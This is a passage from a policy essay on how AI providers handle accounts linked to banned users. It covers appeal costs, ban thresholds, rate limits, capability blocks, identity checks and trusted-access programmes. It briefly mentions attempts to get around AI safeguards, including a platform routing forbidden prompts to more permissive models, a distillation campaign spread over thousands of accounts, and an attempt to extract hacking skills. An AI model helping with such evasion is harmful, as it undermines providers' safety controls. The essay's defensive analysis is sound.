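| Access to data | Export, sometimes restricted | Advance notice to allow export in Europe, with exceptions |

Giving notice takes almost no effort, because software can send it. In an urgent case, the provider can restrict the account first and send the notice immediately afterwards.

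Telling accused users what kind of link was found would make some misuse harder to detect, for the reasons given earlier. A provider could reduce this effect by using a few broad categories, such as payment, device, network, organisation and similar content. Users who know the category can address the actual suspicion in their appeals, which the provider can judge more quickly than general claims of innocence.

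Reviewers are the main expense of human review. Suppose a provider makes 100,000 link-based bans in six months, a fifth of the people appeal, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 10,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff if each spends 900 hours on them. Reviewing every link-based ban in advance would take 56 staff. At the same pace, reviewing all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in early 2026 would have taken more than 6,000. It is therefore realistic to require, at minimum, human review of every appeal, but not of every ban, link-based or not, before it takes effect.

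To satisfy the Amsterdam court's concerns, the reviewer would need to see the evidence, read the person's explanation and have the power to reverse the ban. The provider could check whether the reviews are genuine by secretly including some bans it knows are mistaken.

Ten business days seems a reasonable deadline for deciding an appeal, since OpenAI already aims for it in Britain. The deadline would have little effect without a consequence for missing it, such as returning the account unless there is a specific, serious danger. But resellers could then file thousands of appeals to make the provider miss the deadline. The provider might want to handle those appeals as a batch, which would rely on the link that an innocent person in the batch is disputing. It would have to let people leave the batch, for instance by proving who they are.

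Someone banned because of a link to another account should be able to take their work elsewhere on the first day of the ban, before their appeal is decided, if they have proved that the account is theirs and their own conversations broke no rule. Giving them their data takes little effort where an export tool already exists. A provider has good reason to withhold some conversations from a person who was designing a weapon, and to check that a thief isn't downloading a victim's files, but neither reason applies to this person.

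## What should a provider do about an account that is linked but has done nothing wrong itself?

If a provider leaves a linked account alone, it may let someone it has already banned continue. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The scientists also kept reaching Claude through partner services that did not retain their requests. Claude helped edit write-ups of the virus research, so Anthropic infers that the research continued too.

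When the operator opened those subscriptions, they would have contained nothing objectionable. Anthropic could still have closed any subscription it correctly linked to the operator immediately, because the ban applied to the person, but a wrong link would have cut off a stranger who had just paid.

### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged conversations about gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk.

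She then opened another account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had a system for spotting banned users who return. But the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave its details to the police.

Victims' families accuse OpenAI of failing to act when the shooter opened a second account, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). If O'Leary is right that OpenAI did not know whose account it was, the company failed to link it to her first one. The decision in June 2025 not to call the police was a different kind of failure, because it concerned an account that staff had already found and read.

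O'Leary does not explain why the system missed the second account. A judge has ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs on 8 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The logs may show what she used each account for, but they are unlikely to show how OpenAI's detection worked. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company is contesting the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

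By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised to improve detection of returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) listed "banning other accounts of the same user" among the company's possible responses to a serious violation, which covers an attacker's second account but not an account belonging to her flatmate.

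The attack did enormous harm, but OpenAI might have prevented little of it by closing every account with any connection to the first. OpenAI had already banned this user once, and she opened another account. After a second ban, she might have opened a third, perhaps with another company. We also don't know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

### How sure does a provider need to be?

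Under the rule derived earlier, which weighs the harm *C* of banning an innocent user against the harm *H* that banning an abuser would prevent, a ban is better than doing nothing when the probability of abuse is high enough:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If missing an abuser is nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold for banning an account is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability that it belongs to an abuser. If missing an abuser is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, and 999 of every 1,000 accounts exactly at that threshold belong to innocent people.

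The probability of abuse needed to justify a ban is higher when banned operators can return. Suppose missing an abuser would do 999 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, but a banned abuser comes back and does 90% of the damage anyway. The ban then prevents only 99.9 times the harm of a wrongful ban, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

A provider will also struggle to estimate such small probabilities. To tell accounts with a 0.1% chance of abuse from those with a 0.01% chance, it would have to review thousands of accounts at each level and find the few abusers among them. If it mistook a 0.01% chance for a 0.1% chance, it would ban about 10,000 innocent people for each abuser while believing the figure was 999.

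Even if the estimates were perfect, many people would object to taking something valuable from 999 people to stop one. Airports also burden innocent travellers to stop a few dangerous ones, but they only search people's bags before letting them fly. Travellers accept this largely because the search is brief. An airline would need much better evidence to refuse to carry anyone who shared an address with a suspect than an airport needs to search bags.

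### Why a low threshold favours milder measures

The rule compares a ban with doing nothing, but a provider has other choices. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an innocent user 100 points, and an abuser whom nobody stops does 99,900 points of harm. Blocking only the risky capability, such as help with altering viruses, costs an innocent user one point on average and prevents 90% of the harm. For 1,000 accounts with one abuser among them, the totals are:

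| Response to all 1,000 accounts | Cost to innocent users | Harm by the abuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Ban | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 |
| Block the risky capability | 999 | 9,990 | 10,989 |

Banning everyone is no better than doing nothing, while the block reduces the total by 89%. Once the block is in place, a ban would prevent only the remaining 9,990 points of harm, and it would cost each innocent user another 99. It would be worthwhile only if

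*p* > 99 / (99 + 9,990),

or about 1%. Having a good mild measure therefore makes the provider wait until it is ten times as sure before it bans anyone.

This argument fails if the mild measure doesn't work. If the block prevented only 10% of the harm, the threshold for a ban would be 0.11%, almost the same as with no block. Blocking a capability is most promising where the danger comes from specialised help that few people need. It would do little against an influence operation, which mostly needs ordinary writing.

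### What each measure prevents and costs

| Measure | Most useful against | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Abuse that shows only over many sessions | Less privacy, usually without their knowledge |
| Rate limit | Distillation and spam | Small for casual users, large for programmers |
| Loss of risky capabilities | Weapons work and hacking | Refused questions, which matter most to specialists |
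| Identity check | Throwaway accounts and returning users | Handing over documents, or exclusion if they have none |
| Temporary hold | Urgent danger while staff investigate | Hours or days without access |
| Ban | Confirmed abusers | Loss of a tool and perhaps of income |
| Report to the police | Imminent violence | A police visit or investigation |

Monitoring doesn't interrupt an innocent person's work, and it can provide evidence that a link alone doesn't. When the operator of the scientists' platform returned, Anthropic learned that the platform's developers were testing whether forbidden prompts went to more permissive models, and that the test failed if such a prompt reached Claude. But the operator also benefited from the weeks of monitoring, since Claude wrote much of the code. A provider that monitors a suspect has to decide in advance what would make it step in. It should also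 set an end date, because people can't object to monitoring they don't know about.

Rate limits work best against abuse that depends on volume. At its peak, Alibaba's distillation campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each account had been limited to 100 requests a day, the campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. Most people who chat with Claude would never notice such a limit, though it could stop a programmer's coding agent partway through the workday. It would not have hindered the customer who wrote an orthopoxvirus grant application in an hour, because that work didn't depend on volume.

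Restricting a capability can work even if the provider never identifies the user. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but found the model's safeguards difficult to get past and eventually gave up. But Zhipu also ran a distillation attack on another American company's best model, so a restriction at one company may just move the attacks to another.

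OpenAI is working to give more cautious answers about weapons and violence to users it predicts are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The prediction will sometimes be wrong, and an adult writing about military history may get a vaguer answer. But OpenAI isn't accusing that adult of anything, and they can still use the rest of ChatGPT. A provider could likewise restrict some uses of a linked account without accusing its owner of misuse.

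A temporary hold is harsher, but it gives staff time to look at an account before more harm is done. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several chats in which someone appears fixated on violence. Those pauses would depend on the user's own chats, so a hold based only on a link needs a stronger justification. It also needs a short time limit, because an indefinite hold is effectively a ban.

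Before banning a business over one abusive user, a provider can ask the business to deal with that user. OpenAI does this even when someone uses a developer's app to try to create child sexual abuse material. It tells the developer about the user and lets the developer ban them, then bans the developer if they fail to fix a persistent problem. If OpenAI can give developers that chance over such a serious offence, a provider can usually let an employer remove one abusive employee before it cuts off the whole company. This approach would fail if the employer had ordered the abuse, because a warning would help it hide the evidence.

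Referring an account to the police can do the most good and the most harm. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, more than two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals concerned real threats. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, and the report would be more useful if it included what the police found.

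A link alone is a poor reason to call the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a report in June 2025 would have been based on what the user herself had written. If a provider reported a user's flatmate only because they used the same card, officers might question someone who had only asked ChatGPT for recipes. When a provider reports a real threat, it can mention linked accounts that might help the police find the person, but it should say how it linked them and that they may belong to someone else.

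### How Anthropic checks identity

An identity check looks like a good compromise, because it lets an innocent person show that they are not the banned user. Anthropic began using such checks for some Claude users in 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out that Anthropic has not said which capabilities require a check or what share of users will face one. It is therefore unclear whether a link to a banned account can trigger a check.

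The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. This usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them in Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own, and says it doesn't train models on them. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention and must delete it within time limits that Anthropic sets but does not state on its help page.

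Someone whose check fails can try again, use another document or contact Anthropic. But some honest people have no way to pass. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents, so a refugee who has only temporary papers could be excluded. Someone who has sent their passport to an embassy for a visa, or who has no working camera, could be excluded too. Anthropic accepts documents from "most countries", which leaves out some migrants with genuine papers.

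Others could pass the identity check but don't want to take it. A dissident may reasonably fear that Persona's records could leak or that a court could demand them. A 17-year-old whom Anthropic flagged for using a parent's card might prove they aren't the banned user and still lose the account, because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18.

Innocent users can also fail an identity check, so a failure doesn't prove abuse. Suppose a provider asks for identification from 100 accounts that share a feature with a banned account, and the banned user controls ten of them. Nine of the ten fail or never respond, and the tenth passes with a borrowed document. If 10% of the 90 innocent users also fail or refuse, half of the 18 accounts that failed belong to innocent people. A failed check therefore raises the chance of abuse from 10% to 50%, which may justify limits on an account but is weak grounds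 for a permanent ban.

A passed check is more informative in this example. Only one of the 82 accounts that passed belongs to the abuser, so passing lowers the chance that an account is the abuser's from 10% to about 1%. The provider should then remove the restrictions it imposed because of the link, or innocent users will have handed over their passports without benefiting from it.

### Why a verified name does not settle intent

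Identity checks can help establish who controls an account, but a dangerous person can still pass them. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account after her name became public, which suggests that a name might have been enough to connect the two. If OpenAI had verified her identity on both accounts and kept a record of the first, it might have caught her return months earlier. But her documents would not have shown what she was planning, and a check on the first account alone would probably have confirmed only that she was a real person.

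The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases pose the same problem. At least some could presumably have proved who they were and where they worked, but Anthropic would still have had to judge whether their research was safe. A provider that treated verified users as trustworthy might even examine their requests less carefully.

Verified names can also create false links. Two accounts can both be verified under the name Maria Garcia and belong to different people. A provider would need a document number or date of birth to tell them apart, so it would have to keep more personal data to make fewer mistakes. Anthropic says it uses verification data to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, but does not say whether this includes comparing a new user with people it has banned.

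### Trusted access for biology and hacking

Trusted-access programmes ask users to show in advance that they have a legitimate reason to use a risky capability. If a virologist's laboratory vouched for a project, for example, the provider could allow requests that it refuses from other customers.

Anthropic considers such programmes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier strict enough to stop all weapons work would also block medical work. It also wants providers to keep enough data to notice misuse by people they have admitted. Keeping this data would partly answer the objection that credentials don't reveal intent, but a drug company may not want a provider to have records of its unpublished compounds.

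Trusted access is also fairer than a ban to people with suspicious links. The provider doesn't have to decide that anyone is guilty, and someone it turns away can still use the service for everything outside the programme. But it is fairer only if the provider judges each application on its own evidence. Rejecting a scientist because she once shared a network address with a banned account would still be guilt by association.

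Good credentials don't guarantee good behaviour either. One user who was writing specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon presented themselves to Claude as an equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic thinks they worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer. In computer security, a strong record can even come from crime. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into, through official programmes for reporting security flaws. A provider that accepted such rewards as proof of good character might have admitted this person.

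The main objection to trusted access is that it shuts out people who have no institution to vouch for them. Many capable security researchers work alone, and a biologist may be retired, between jobs or employed by a small laboratory with nobody to answer a provider's questions. Universities in rich countries would qualify most easily, so the programmes could widen their existing advantage. Those excluded would include some people already disadvantaged by account linking, such as migrants and those who connect through crowded networks.

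Providers can reduce this harm by restricting as little as possible. A student should be able to ask how vaccines work without anyone's permission, even if help with making a virus more transmissible requires a thorough check. A provider could also accept published work, or a recommendation from a researcher it already trusts, as evidence that a user is legitimate. Recommendations also create links between accounts, though, so if one recommended user turned out to be dangerous, the provider would have to avoid treating the others as accomplices.

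Security researchers can often also qualify by showing that they have permission for a particular test. Someone who wants Claude to look for flaws in a website could prove that they control it by placing a code chosen by the provider on one of its pages. The provider could then allow tests of only that site, without asking where the person works or whose card they use. This wouldn't work in biology, because a virus has no owner who can consent to an experiment, so a biologist without an institution would still need someone to vouch for the work.
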